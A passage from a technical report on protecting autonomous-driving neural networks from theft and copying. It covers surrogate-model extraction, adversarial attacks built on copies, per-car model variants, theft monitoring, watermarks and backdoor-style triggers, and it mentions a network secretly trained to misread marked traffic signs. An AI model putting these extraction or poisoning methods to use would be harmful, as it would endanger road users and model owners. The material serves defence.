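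**Resale and scrapping.** A new owner needs the driving model but not the previous owner's recordings or accounts. Acharya and colleagues want makers to build secure deletion into the factory reset. Annex 5 of Regulation 155 covers data leaks at resale and after accidents or theft, but the corresponding mitigation concerns personal data, so the maker has to plan for the model separately.

The developer often doesn't learn when a car is scrapped. The maker could arrange for insurers and dismantlers to report serial numbers, and pay for returned computers. If 4,000 of the 80,000 cars leave the road each year, paying $50 per computer would cost at most $200,000 annually. These measures would reduce the supply of cheap computers, though a determined attacker could still buy a whole car.

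Blocking a scrapped computer prevents it from receiving new models and keys but, as Oesch and colleagues point out, cannot recover weights that someone has already extracted. Blocking also matters because the computer may hold other credentials. According to TechRadar's *An unpatchable AMD chip flaw is jailbreaking Tesla cars*, TU Berlin researchers extracted a key from a Tesla infotainment computer, and the key could identify a car to the company's services.

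A computer can't erase itself on command if it has no power. The developer could make the model key expire if the computer has not contacted the server for a year, but then a car stored for longer than that would lose its driver assistance until it reconnected. The server would also have to keep running until the last car was off the road. Regulation 155 already defines the period after production as lasting until no vehicle of the type is operational. Expiring keys make sense for prototypes and robotaxis that the company owns, but are much harder to justify for private cars.

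Oesch and colleagues warn that quarantining a healthy device can do as much harm as an attack. If the server blocks a car by mistake, the car may miss a safety fix. A person should therefore review the evidence before the server blocks a car, and the car's current model should keep working in the meantime.

### Giving cars different models

Giving cars different models might stop an adversarial example built on one captured computer from working on all the others. It would not help against a competitor that wants a working model, because stealing any one of them would be enough.

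*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents VeilNN, a method for generating variants without training each one from scratch. VeilNN adds groups of artificial neurons whose effects cancel out, slightly changes the weights, and splits or merges layers, so every device has a network with a different structure and slightly different behaviour. In tests on image classifiers, it blocked about 49% of attacks built on another device's copy, averaged over five attack methods. An attacker with the original model succeeded 80% of the time, so the variants give little protection against an insider or a partner who has the original weights.

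The variants' accuracy differed from the original's by 3.29% on average, which is a lot for a system that has to recognise pedestrians. *Mind Your Boundaries* (2026), by members of the same team, reports an accuracy loss of less than 1% and 44% better protection than the strongest alternative tested. Neither method has been tried in a fleet of cars.

Attackers can also capture more than one computer. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied a network that identifies file types for Gmail. An attacker with direct access to the model could fool it about 90% of the time by changing ten bytes of a file. The same kind of attack worked only 35% of the time against a model trained from a different random starting point. But the researchers regained most of the lost success when they built each attack to fool several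 substitute models at once. An attacker targeting a car fleet could buy more of its computers instead of training substitutes.

A developer could also keep one model for the whole fleet and replace it after a leak. In *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024) train each new version with additional synthetic images unrelated to the task. Each version learns different irrelevant features, so it has different weaknesses. They argue that retraining from a new random starting point is not enough, because models trained on the same data tend to have similar weaknesses. In three image-classification tasks, their versions resisted attacks based on earlier leaked versions better than existing methods did. The approach depends on the owner noticing the leak, and an attacker with a car can capture the new version too.

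The main obstacle is safety testing. If running one variant through the developer's simulated drives costs $4,000 in computing time, testing 80,000 variants would cost $320 million per release. Testing only a sample would be cheaper, but the maker would have to convince itself and the approval authority that the untested variants are equally safe.

Ten variants would cost only $40,000 to test, and each would run in 8,000 cars. An attacker who bought computers at random would need about 29 on average to collect all ten:

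10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29

Far fewer might be enough, because an attack that fools three or four variants may well fool the rest. Oesch and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how protection changes with the number of captured devices. Until someone measures this for driving models, a vehicle maker would probably get more safety from the same money by making its one model harder to fool.

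### Access for owners, repairers and investigators

The TU Berlin team argued in its CCC talk that the security protecting Tesla's models from competitors also keeps outsiders from camera recordings and sensor data that could help explain crashes. A lawsuit over a fatal 2019 crash in Florida supports this. Tesla said it did not have a crucial recording from the car, as Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. In 2024, a hacker working for the victims' side found the recording in a copy of the car's Autopilot computer, marked for deletion, along with evidence that Tesla's servers had received it moments after the crash.

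Tesla's lawyer called its handling of the data "clumsy", and the judge did not find enough evidence that the initial failure to produce it was intentional. In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it. Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict. The hacker says Tesla's tighter controls would prevent him from recovering such data today.

In the same case, an expert witness warned that just switching on the Autopilot unit could start an update and endanger the recording. A maker that automatically wiped every written-off computer could also destroy evidence. Makers should instead block the unit's credentials on the server first, and erase the model key only after the owner, the insurer and any investigators have released the unit.

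The law gives people several routes to repair information and data.

| Purpose | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Regulation 2018/858 gives independent workshops access to repair information and the diagnostic port, for a reasonable fee | State laws, notably in Massachusetts and Maine; a federal copyright exemption for bypassing software locks to repair a vehicle |
| Data | The Data Act gives users access to data from their use of a connected product, with safeguards for trade secrets | The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the owner or lessee the owner of data in the crash recorder; a 2024 copyright exemption covers access to a vehicle's operational data |
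| Security research | Lawful users may study how a program works and decompile it for limited purposes; national hacking laws still apply | A copyright exemption covers good-faith research on lawfully acquired devices; other laws still apply |

The American copyright exemptions last until October 2027 unless the authorities renew them. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that car makers may not add conditions for access to the diagnostic port, such as a compulsory online login, beyond those in the EU's own regulation. A maker should check its workshop controls against this ruling and any later amendments. It can't use Regulation 155 to justify refusing access, because that regulation expressly leaves the laws on access and replacement parts in force.

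None of these rules gives a car owner a general right to the model's weights, and most owners and repairers don't need them. If the weights have their own key, as in Tesla's Hardware 4, a maker can provide a signed export program that copies crash recordings but can't access the weight key. The export should include the camera images, the objects the system detected, the path it planned, the driver's actions, and the model's hash. A few seconds of output from each crash would probably be too little to train a useful surrogate.

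If the computer is too damaged to run the program, a neutral laboratory could recover the storage and decrypt only the recordings. Tesla did something similar in a Chinese lawsuit when it gave a third party the key to decode locally stored crash data, according to testimony published by the Oregon Legislature.

Investigators sometimes need access to a model's weights. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) simulated a case in which someone had secretly trained a network to misread traffic signs that carried a certain mark. A method that could inspect the weights found the manipulation every time, while one that could only query the network never did. The researchers also recovered 30 networks from memory with complete accuracy, but those networks ran on standard, unprotected software in a laboratory. Hardware that hides the weights would presumably prevent such recovery.

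The maker can instead keep every release in escrow and let investigators examine the one whose hash matches the crash record. The investigators could run tests and inspect the weights on an isolated computer at a neutral laboratory, then take away the results but not the file. If each car had its own variant, the maker would have to keep all 80,000 or be able to recreate each one exactly.

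## Limiting imitation of a model from its behaviour

Even if hardware hides a driving model's weights, people can still observe how the car drives. The owner can film the road and record the steering, and anyone can watch from the next lane. A competitor or attacker can use the recordings to train a surrogate model, a network that imitates the original. Researchers have made fairly good copies of networks that detect objects or read signs this way, but a complete driving model looks much harder to copy.

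### How surrogate training works

The attacker first collects inputs, such as road images. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) points out that these have to come from a substitute source, because the attacker can't get the owner's training data. The attacker then runs m inputs through the original model f, records its answers, and adjusts the weights θ of the surrogate g to make the average disagreement as small as possible:

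minimise over θ: (1/m) × Σᵢ L(g(xᵢ; θ), f(xᵢ))

L measures how far apart two answers are. For a sign classifier, it could compare the probabilities given to each sign, and for a planner, it could be the squared distance between two paths. The formula doesn't contain the correct answers, so the attacker doesn't have to pay people to label the images.

*In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) reports that an attacker with many images needs to query the original model on only a small fraction of them.

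There are two ways to judge the result, where y is the correct answer:

accuracy = share of test inputs for which g(x) = y

agreement = share of test inputs for which g(x) = f(x)

If the original misreads a faded 30 km/h sign as 80, a copy that reads it correctly gains accuracy but loses agreement with the original. Jagielski and Papernot argue that someone who wants to use the copy commercially cares about accuracy, while someone preparing another attack cares about agreement, because they are looking for the original's mistakes. Agreement can't be calculated from accuracy alone. If the original is right on 97% of test images and the copy on 94%, they could agree on anywhere from 91% to 97% of the images.

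### Copies of perception networks

In *Emerging AI Security Threats for Autonomous Cars*, Lekkala, Motwani and colleagues (2021) reported an early result from Bosch's engineering company in India. They copied a pedestrian detector using only synthetic images. The copy scored 85.7% for overlap (the area two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together), compared with 96.1% for the original.

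They also copied a classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign. A copy trained on the original's answers to random square blobs reached 91.69% top-5 accuracy, meaning the right sign was among its five most likely answers 91.69% of the time. Adding noisy versions of a small sample of the original dataset raised this to 94.47%. The original's test accuracy was 97%, but the paper doesn't make clear whether that is also a top-5 figure. If it isn't, the copies were further behind the original than they appear. Top-5 accuracy is also a lenient measure for a car, which has to act on a single reading of each sign.

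The paper shows that such copying can work, but it is only six pages long and doesn't report how many queries the copies took, so it doesn't establish what resources an attacker would need. The team that wrote it was also developing AIShield, a product that defends against this kind of attack.

In *Bounding-box Watermarking*, Koda and Morikawa (2025) treated an object detector as a cloud service and trained a smaller network on its outputs. The table gives detection scores in per cent, where a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

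| Test set | Original | Copy | Same small network, trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 96.60 | 82.41 | 82.34 |
| Everyday objects (VOC) | 70.75 | 67.38 | 71.35 |
| Everyday objects (COCO subset) | 64.82 | 52.29 | 53.09 |

The copies did nearly as well as networks trained on the same images with correct labels, so the original's outputs were a good substitute for labelling. Those outputs did not make up for a smaller network or fewer images. The traffic-sign copy was trained on 692 images, compared with 3,298 for the original. An attacker might do worse, because the copies were trained on images from the same datasets as the original's.

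### TaskMaster and the car's position

In *Play the Imitation Game*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) copied a different part of a driving system, the software that works out the car's position. It uses a Kalman filter, a method that combines data from satellite positioning, lidar and motion sensors, weighting each by its reliability. The filter's structure is public, but the numbers describing each sensor's reliability are not. A developer of the filter in Baidu's Apollo driving system told the researchers that a specialised team needed more than six months to tune it.

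Their attack, TaskMaster, adjusts a substitute filter until its results match recordings of the original. It needed 1,000 data points, or about 25 seconds of driving, and roughly 11 hours of training on one graphics card. The researchers tested it on recorded drives using their own filter and Apollo's. The table shows how much the copy's results differed from the original's.

| What the attacker can record | Researchers' own filter | Apollo's filter |
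|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings and the filter's output, from inside the car | 3–9 cm | 0.4–1.2 m |
| Sensor readings and the commands to steer, brake and accelerate | 1–4 cm | 0.6–1.3 m |
| Estimates made from a following car | 0.6–5.7 m | 1.3–3.1 m |

The centimetre results apply to a filter whose structure the attackers knew completely. Apollo's filter has extra components that they could not reproduce. Its developers report an accuracy of about 5 cm, while two academic filters already achieve 1.2 and 1.9 metres. A copy of Apollo's filter that is a metre off has therefore lost most of what made the original valuable.

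TaskMaster also had very little to recover. The secret consists of four small matrices, and TaskMaster reduced the search for one of them to four numbers. This does not show that 25 seconds of driving is enough to copy a driving network with billions of weights.

### Copies of complete driving models

*Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) copied control models trained by trial and error. The copies could match the originals' performance when trained with the same family of learning algorithm, but rarely did with a different one.

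For end-to-end driving, some of the best evidence comes from a project with a defensive purpose. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, wanted to find traffic situations in which two published planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, would crash. The team, from the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz, built a surrogate of each. They kept the part of the original that plans the path and replaced the part that processes images with a small network A, which receives an exact description b of the surrounding traffic. They trained A to minimise:

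λ₁ ‖A(b) − c‖² + λ₂ ‖p(b) − τ‖²

Here c is the data that the original's image-processing part passes to its planning part, τ is the path the original chose, p(b) is the surrogate's path, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights of the terms. Someone who can only watch the car has neither c nor the original's planning part, so they can use only the second term and must train their own planner.

Even with both advantages, the surrogates' paths differed from the originals' about as much as the originals' differed from the human driver's. On 5,119 recorded scenes, the surrogates predicted 57% of SparseDrive's collisions and 54% of DiffusionDrive's. These percentages are rough because the originals collided in only about 82 and 68 scenes. The surrogates may have missed some collisions because they were given perfect information about the traffic, but an outsider with less access would probably miss more.

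A rival could also train on recordings of another maker's cars. The closest published test seems to be TaskMaster's following car, which the researchers simulated by adding noise to recorded data. A follower trying to copy a neural network also doesn't know exactly what the other car's cameras saw. An owner who mounts cameras on the car gets better data, but most of it shows uneventful driving. Seyam and colleagues cite an estimate that safety-critical interactions make up less than 0.03% of driving time, or less than 18 minutes in 1,000 hours of recordings.

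### What imitation does not yield

A surrogate does not contain the original's weights. Jagielski and Papernot describe an experiment in which researchers ran the same training process twice, with the same data and design, and got two different networks because of random starting weights, the random order of the training data and small variations in the graphics processor's arithmetic. Other methods can calculate the weights of small networks from carefully chosen inputs and very precise outputs, but a car that reveals only its steering and braking gives an attacker far less information. Recovering weights from the hardware is a separate attack.

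Imitating a model does not produce a copy with proven behaviour in rare situations either. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji, 2026) copied classifiers for census data, medical images and text, then made 5,000 slightly different variants of each copy by randomly switching off some of its neurons. On the census data, most variants agreed with the original in more than 85% of cases. Yet for between 20% and 100% of the people in the data, at least one variant gave a different answer from the copy. One different answer among 5,000 variants is enough for a person to be counted, so this range makes the disagreement look worse than it is. But on the income data, even with few neurons switched off, the worst single variant disagreed with the copy in 8% to 10% of cases.

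That study did not include a driving model, but the same problem applies to one. A surrogate can have high average agreement with the original and still fail to brake for a child who runs out between parked cars. The original's safety tests do not rule this out, because they covered a different network. A rival would have to test the surrogate from scratch before selling it.

A rival may be able to get a basic driving model without imitating anyone's. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) released a camera-only driving model with 68 million parameters, along with its data and training code. Training takes less than a day on eight data-centre processors, which would cost under $400 at $2 per processor-hour. The model outperformed two of NVIDIA's earlier Alpamayo models in a driving simulator, though this doesn't show that it is safe on the road. Imitation is therefore most attractive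 when the original is much better than the public models. If the original is better because it handles rare situations well, a surrogate is less likely to capture that ability than any other.

### Attacks built on a copy

An imperfect copy can be good enough for an attacker who wants to fool the car's model, at least with digital images. Lekkala and colleagues used their copied pedestrian detector to calculate adversarial noise, then added the noise to images for the original. The noise fooled the original at a strength of 7%, compared with 5% for noise calculated with full access to that detector.

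Attacks carry over much less reliably between separately trained models. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) found that one detector's score fell by 43.38% under an attack with full access to it, but by only 4.41% on average when the attack used other detectors. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested interference patterns on four end-to-end planners and found almost no effect on planners with a different architecture and some effect on those from the same family.

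*Beyond Crash* (2026) found the opposite for two closely related models. It tested printed patches designed on one version of a driving model called TCP against another version, which had different weights and some different layers. The patches scored 100% on one measure of success and did about as well as an attack with full access on the other. Both versions used the same type of network to process images, which may explain much of the result.

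These experiments used existing models as stand-ins, but a surrogate trained to imitate a particular car might work better. The experiments also suggest that attackers benefit from knowing which family a model belongs to. A company that builds on a public model gives attackers a closely related model, and they may be able to get an older release from a scrapped car. The company should test its product against attacks built with the public model and with its own older releases.

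Fooling the model does not always change the car's course. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) used patches in a simulator to make the driving model TCP predict a weaker right turn, but the car still steered normally because hand-written rules overrode the prediction. In one simulated town, rules based on satellite positioning made steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations. *Beyond Crash* reports successful attacks on versions of the same model, so a vehicle maker should test whether its own rules stop such attacks.

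### Restricting what the car reveals

A production car doesn't need to give its owner confidence scores or the data that passes between parts of the network. Removing them from diagnostic messages and ordinary logs has little downside, but it doesn't prevent copying. The detector that Koda and Morikawa copied returned only the type and position of each object, without confidence scores. *D-ADD* (2025) cites an attack that produced good copies of image classifiers from their final answers alone. Some attackers don't need a copy. Gupta and Passerone describe an object, designed using only final outputs, that misled seven 3D detection models.

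When engineers investigating a fault need the data passed between parts of the network, the car can release it through a signed diagnostic session. The engineers get the same permission as workshops, which is short-lived and covers a single car.

TaskMaster shows how much an attacker can gain from access to the car's internal messages. With the researchers' own filter, recording inside the car gave errors of centimetres, while following the car gave errors of up to several metres. But hiding only the filter's output would not have helped, because attackers who recorded the sensor readings and driving commands did slightly better without that output. Zhang and colleagues suggest encrypting all internal messages. An owner could then still install separate sensors to measure how the car moves, but the recordings would be less precise.

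The driving computer should also accept images only from cameras that can prove their identity. Otherwise, an owner could connect a computer in place of the camera and feed the model millions of chosen images. With this protection, the owner has to stage scenes in front of a real camera, which takes much longer.

### Limiting queries

Query limits make sense for a model in the cloud, for example when a partner submits recorded drives for evaluation, because the server can count each customer's requests and look for unusual ones. But a limit high enough for the partner's legitimate work may also be high enough to allow copying. Koda and Morikawa needed only 692 training images to copy a traffic-sign model, and a camera that takes 30 images per second produces that many in about 23 seconds. Consecutive images are nearly identical, so an attacker would need a more varied selection, but a partner's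 ordinary test recordings could provide one.

The developer can still use request limits to stop bulk copying, and request logs to investigate it later. It should apply the limits to each partner company as a whole, since a partner could otherwise spread its requests over several accounts. Jagielski and Papernot warn that some kinds of copying may be impossible to prevent if the attacker can make enough requests and the answers are accurate.

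A car's owner uses the model directly, without going through a server. The model has to process every image while the car is driving, so a daily query limit would switch off driver assistance partway through a journey. The car also can't distinguish a thief's commute from any other driver's. A query limit would not affect someone observing the car from a vehicle behind it, because they send the model no queries.

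### Altering the outputs

Some defences slightly change a model's answers so that a surrogate trained on them learns the wrong thing. Koda and Morikawa point out that a cloud service can't reliably identify attackers from their queries, so honest customers receive the altered answers too. Nayan and colleagues tested published attacks and defences, including defences that alter outputs, on real models. They found that the methods may perform worse than their papers report and can require a lot of computing power.

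Even small changes to a model's outputs can affect how a car drives. Suppose the system estimates the distance to a pedestrian from the height of the detected box. If the box were made 5% taller, a pedestrian 40 metres away would appear to be 38 metres away, and the car might brake too early. If it were made 5% shorter, the pedestrian would appear to be 42 metres away, and the car might brake too late. The maker would have to repeat its safety tests with the altered outputs. An attacker could average out small random changes over many drives, and a surrogate would learn consistent changes as part of the original's driving style.

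The developer could give the planner exact outputs and alter only the data that leaves the driving computer. This avoids the direct safety problem, but the car's movements would still reveal the real decisions. Crash records must also stay exact.

Altered data may be more useful in datasets that a company publishes. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) describes a way to alter the images in robot demonstrations so that researchers can still use them to evaluate existing models, but new models trained on them fail under normal conditions. The work concerns robots, not cars, and the method can't protect recordings that others make on public roads.

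### Contract terms and a stronger model

Some AI companies, including OpenAI (Koda and Morikawa), prohibit customers from using a model's answers to train competing models. An autonomous driving developer's ban on such training should apply to cloud customers as well as project partners. It should cover labels, planned paths and simulator results, and state whether the customer may keep them after the project. The developer may need evidence such as a watermark (a hidden mark that shows who owns a model) to prove that a customer broke the ban.

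The developer has an advantage over attackers who want to make the car crash because it can search for weaknesses in the exact model. Seyam and colleagues generated 50 dangerous scenes for each of their planners, using about 100 processor-hours per planner. Retraining on these scenes cut SparseDrive's collision rate in simulated emergencies from 28.0% to 12.2%, and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 19.2%. Retraining DiffusionDrive on the scenes made for SparseDrive cut its rate by only 6.7 percentage points, instead of 18.3. The scenes involved dangerous manoeuvres by another vehicle, so the developer would need separate tests for printed patches.

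## Detecting a theft and proving that a model is a copy

Apple learned of its loss after an employee was evasive when resigning, Waymo through a misdirected email, and Valeo through a shared screen. To avoid relying on such luck, a developer has to watch for signs of theft. If it finds a suspicious model, it has to show that the model is a copy and not a good product trained independently for the same roads.

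### Warning signs

Nearly every sign of theft also has innocent causes, so each one needs a quick check that doesn't accuse anybody.

| Place | Sign | Common innocent cause | Quick check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development systems | Someone reads many versions of the weights, or exports them outside the release process | A release deadline | Look for a matching job or approved request |
| Partner companies | Requests from an unlisted site or account, or far more requests than the test plan needs | A new subcontractor | Ask the partner's named contact |
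| Fleet | Failed attestation, repeated restarts, one identity in two places | A faulty update, a failing power supply, a salvaged part | Compare cars with the same release; read the repair records |
| Parts and software markets | Unlocked driving computers, prototypes, decrypted firmware | Legal resale of used parts | Buy the item and look up its serial number |
| Rival products | The same odd driving errors | The same public data or base model | Stage the same scenes for other companies' cars |

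A developer can get a clearer sign of theft by placing a decoy in its repository, a file that looks like release weights but that no job uses, and triggering an alarm when anyone opens it. An engineer may open the file out of curiosity, but alarms will be rare enough to investigate every one.

Fleet signals are less reliable than they look. Oesch and colleagues caution that attestation and monitoring can't guarantee how a device will behave later. An attacker who has a car's computer on a bench can also keep it offline. A voltage attack may crash the computer thousands of times in an afternoon, but the developer will see those restarts only if the computer reconnects and sends its log. Losing contact with a computer isn't strong evidence of theft either, because computers also stop reporting when their cars are scrapped.

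A cloned identity is more serious. If the same credential connects from Munich and Madrid within an hour, someone has probably extracted a key, though that does not prove they also have the weights.

Good driving by a rival's cars is weak evidence that the rival copied a model. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, point out that different robot-control models can behave very similarly when they succeed at the same task. Shared mistakes, such as both companies' cars braking for the same advertising poster, are stronger evidence. But both companies may have trained on the same wrongly labelled images, so a shared mistake is only a reason to run a formal test.

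### Most alarms are false

Suppose a developer has 3,000 staff, two of whom steal a model in a given year. Its monitoring system detects 90% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of innocent staff each month. The expected number of alarms per year is:

false alarms: 3,000 × 12 × 1% = 360

true alarms: 2 × 90% = 1.8

Only about one alarm in 200 points to a thief. If the false-alarm rate were ten times lower, the share would still be only one in 21. The developer can raise that share by requiring two signals in the same month, or by monitoring only the people who can open the weights.

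| Rule | False alarms per year | True alarms per year | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, all 3,000 staff | 360 | 1.8 | 0.5% |
| Two independent signals, all staff | 3.6 | 1.62 | 31% |
| Two signals, where 20% of those wrongly flagged by one also trigger the other | 72 | 1.62 | 2% |
| One signal, 40 people with access to the weights | 4.8 | At most 1.8 | At most 27% |

Combining two signals adds little if they have a common cause. In the week before a release, the same engineers read many versions of the weights and export some of them, so "many reads" and "many exports" will often flag the same innocent people. It is better to combine unusual reading with an export that has no approved request, because a deadline doesn't explain the missing request. A rule that requires two signals also misses more thieves than a rule that requires one, so the developer should check any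 transfer of complete weights to an unapproved destination, even without a second signal.

At 20 minutes each, a first look at 360 alarms a year takes 120 hours, which is manageable for a large developer. To avoid treating 360 employees as suspects, the analyst should first see each event without a name, and learn the name only if no job, request or repair record explains the event. A person, not the monitoring software, should decide what happens next.

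Monitoring should be limited to access logs, exports and logins on the systems that hold the weights. The employer should not examine private messages, webcams or personal phones unless a specific investigation gives it lawful grounds to do so. It should tell staff what it records and for how long, and keep the results out of performance reviews. Once an alarm has been explained, the employer should delete the file on it quickly, even if it keeps the access logs for longer. Data-protection law in the European Union generally requires such monitoring to be necessary and proportionate, and in Germany the works council has a say in it.

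Nationality should never count as a sign of theft. Several engineers in the American court cases left for Chinese companies, but almost everyone who shares their background is innocent. Using nationality would be discriminatory, and the additional false alarms would make real evidence harder to find.

### Marks in the weights

A watermark lets the owner recognise its model after someone has renamed or retrained it. One kind sits in the weights themselves. *Robust and Stealthy White-Box Watermarking for Intellectual Property Protection* (2026) describes a version for networks that detect objects in aerial and satellite images:

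1. The owner chooses 128 pairs of weights that have little effect on detection.
2. During training, the owner pushes the two weights in each pair apart. If the first is larger, the pair stands for a 1, and if it is smaller, for a 0.
3. To check a suspect model, the owner reads the same pairs and counts how many match the registered code.

Unmarked models matched about 50% of the code, as expected by chance. Marked models matched 100%, even after 100 rounds of further training on the task (fine-tuning) and after conversion to 8-bit weights. The mark changed detection accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The paper sets the threshold for a match at 75%, or 96 of the 128 pairs. If the pairs behave like independent coin tosses, an unrelated model has about a 6 in a billion chance of reaching that threshold.

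The paper doesn't address thieves who adapt to the mark, leaving them for future work. Such a thief could move the marked weights by rearranging the model's neurons, the same technique that can hinder side-channel attacks. The owner might reverse this by matching the suspect model's neurons with those in the original. Converting a model for a particular chip can also merge or rescale weights, so the owner should test whether it can still read the mark in the compiled model.

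The main drawback is that the owner needs access to the suspect's weights to read the code, and a rival that protects its cars well will have encrypted them.

### Secret triggers

A trigger is a secret input that makes a marked model give a prearranged answer, so the owner can test for the mark without inspecting the weights. In *Copyright Verification and Traceability for Remote Sensing Object Detection Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) added a small black-and-white grid to 4% of their training images and taught detectors to report an aeroplane wherever the grid appeared. After 30 rounds of fine-tuning, the detectors still responded to over 91% of the triggers.

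A watermark that made a car's model report a pedestrian wherever it saw a certain grid would be dangerous, because anyone who discovered the pattern could print it and make the cars brake. The owner could instead use digital noise that no camera would record, but would then have to feed images directly into a rival car's computer to test it.

Sun and colleagues avoid the problem in GuardVLA, a watermark for models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They train the model on images with a faint hidden message. Nothing triggers the mark in normal use. An examiner checks for it by temporarily replacing one internal part of the model and attaching a classifier that estimates the probability that the mark is present. In tests with three models on simulated robot-arm tasks, the estimate was at least 99.7% for marked models and at most 0.6% for unmarked ones.

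It stayed near 100% after fine-tuning on other tasks, compression to 4-bit weights and distillation. But the distillation copied the model's internal data as well as its movements, and someone who only watches a car cannot copy that data. The examiner also needs access to the suspect model's internal parts.

In one of the team's control experiments, run without the replacement part, the classifier detected the mark with 98% confidence in an official model that had never carried it. Before accusing a rival, an owner should therefore try its test on clean models that it did not use to develop the test.

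### Marks that pass to a surrogate

A surrogate trained on a model's ordinary answers usually doesn't inherit a hidden trigger, because the trigger never appears in its training data. *Watermarking Graph Neural Networks via Explanations for Ownership Protection* (2025) explains the loss of its own watermark during distillation in much the same way.

Koda and Morikawa therefore put the mark into the ordinary answers of a cloud service. The service slightly enlarges the boxes around a narrow group of objects, such as compact cars, and a surrogate learns to do the same. To check a suspect model, the owner compares the sizes of the model's boxes for that group with the sizes of its boxes for everything else. On a set of everyday objects, enlarging 2% of the boxes by 5% was enough to separate all 30 copies from all 30 models that were not copies.

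Copies were harder to identify in the traffic-sign tests. With 3% of the boxes enlarged by 5%, a randomly chosen copy looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent model 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Pruning (setting small weights to zero), fine-tuning and distillation could not easily remove the mark without damaging the copy's ability to detect objects. A thief who recognised and corrected 80% of the altered boxes was much more successful. On traffic signs, this reduced the 91% to 41%, and even with boxes enlarged by 20% the figure was only 62%.

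This mark could suit a service that evaluates a partner's recordings, but not the car itself, where altered boxes could affect braking.

*Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (Amir, Flageat and Prorok, 2025) describes a way to watermark a robot's motion. Some robot controllers choose their movements partly at random, and the method shapes that randomness into a secret pattern of frequencies. The researchers detected the pattern in video of simulated and real robots, without access to the robot's computer. This would be convenient for comparing cars on a public road. But a car's steering has to be smooth, a thief could filter out small variations, and nobody seems to have tested the method on a driving model.

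### How well the marks survive

The figures below measure different things (code bits read, triggers answered or a classifier's confidence), so they don't rank the methods.

| Mark | Tested on | After fine-tuning | After pruning or compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of weight pairs | Aerial-image detectors | 100% | 100% with 8-bit weights |
| Chen and colleagues' grid trigger | Aerial-image detectors | Over 91% | Above 70% until the detector is nearly useless |
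| Chen and colleagues' code in the weights | Aerial-image detectors | Over 99% | Over 99% until the detector is nearly useless |
| GuardVLA | Robot-arm models | Near 100% | 100% with 4-bit weights |

A watermark's ability to survive changes to a stolen model can depend heavily on the trigger images used to detect it. *Safe and Robust Watermark Injection with a Single OoD Image* (2023) compared two kinds of trigger in a traffic-sign classifier. After fine-tuning or pruning, the classifier's response to triggers based on ordinary sign images fell below 1%, while its response to triggers based on unrelated images stayed above 67%. Retraining on road signs mainly changes how a network handles road signs, so the triggers based on unrelated images were more likely to survive. *DeepTracer* (2025) retrained a classifier of clothing images to read handwritten digits, and between 80% and 87% of the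 triggers still worked.

*Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) observes that most claims that trigger watermarks are robust have little theoretical support. A developer should run its own tests of whether the watermark can be removed, including at least as much retraining as a rival would need to adapt the model to different cameras.

### Fingerprints that nobody had to add

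A developer that forgot to mark its model can look for a natural fingerprint. It searches for inputs close to a decision boundary, where a tiny change would alter the model's answer. Two independently trained networks usually draw these boundaries in slightly different places, so a suspect that makes the same mistakes on many such inputs may be a copy. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, write the condition for each test input x as:

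original(x) = suspect(x) ≠ correct answer

Other methods compare the two models' complete outputs and report a match if the average difference is small enough. Neither approach changes the model, so the vehicle maker doesn't have to repeat any safety tests.

Most of this research concerns classifiers. *UniReFP* (2026) describes fingerprinting for object detection and image segmentation as largely unexplored. It adds that reusing a stolen model for another task can defeat existing checks, because the new model produces a different kind of output. For instance, a thief might build a pedestrian detector on the image-processing part of a stolen sign classifier.

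### Tracing the copy that leaked

A mark shared by every copy identifies the owner, but to find out which copy leaked, the owner needs a different mark in each one. Chen and colleagues add a separate code for each buyer to a small set of the model's weights, which takes only five to ten rounds of extra training. They compare a stolen model's code with their list and name the buyer whose code matches best.

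One car's code will always match a suspect model best, even if the model wasn't stolen, so the owner also needs a minimum score. Suppose each of 80,000 cars had its own random 128-bit code. The best match between an unrelated model and those codes would typically be about 88 bits, or 69%. With a threshold of 96 bits, the chance of wrongly naming some car would be about one in 2,000, compared with 6 in a billion for a single code. An owner who marks more copies therefore needs a stricter threshold to keep the risk of a false match the same.

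Two suppliers can also work together to find the marks by comparing their copies to see which weights differ. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025) used 100 differently marked copies to test a marking method against such collusion, pruning, fine-tuning and an attack in which a user switches off the add-on module that carries the mark. It reports that the marks remained robust when users updated the model.

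For most developers of driving models, a mark for each supplier and vehicle maker makes more sense than one for each car. A developer with ten partners would need ten marked versions, while marking each of 80,000 cars would require 80,000 different files and complicate updates. A mark for each car type or production batch would be a reasonable compromise.

The developer has to mark the model early, because an engineer could otherwise copy an intermediate save that is nearly finished but has no mark. A mark identifies which copy was stolen but doesn't show who stole it. If a stolen model carries a supplier's code, the thief could work for the supplier, have broken into its systems, or have taken the developer's own archived copy of that version. Deleting such archived copies rules out the last possibility.

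### How strong is a match?

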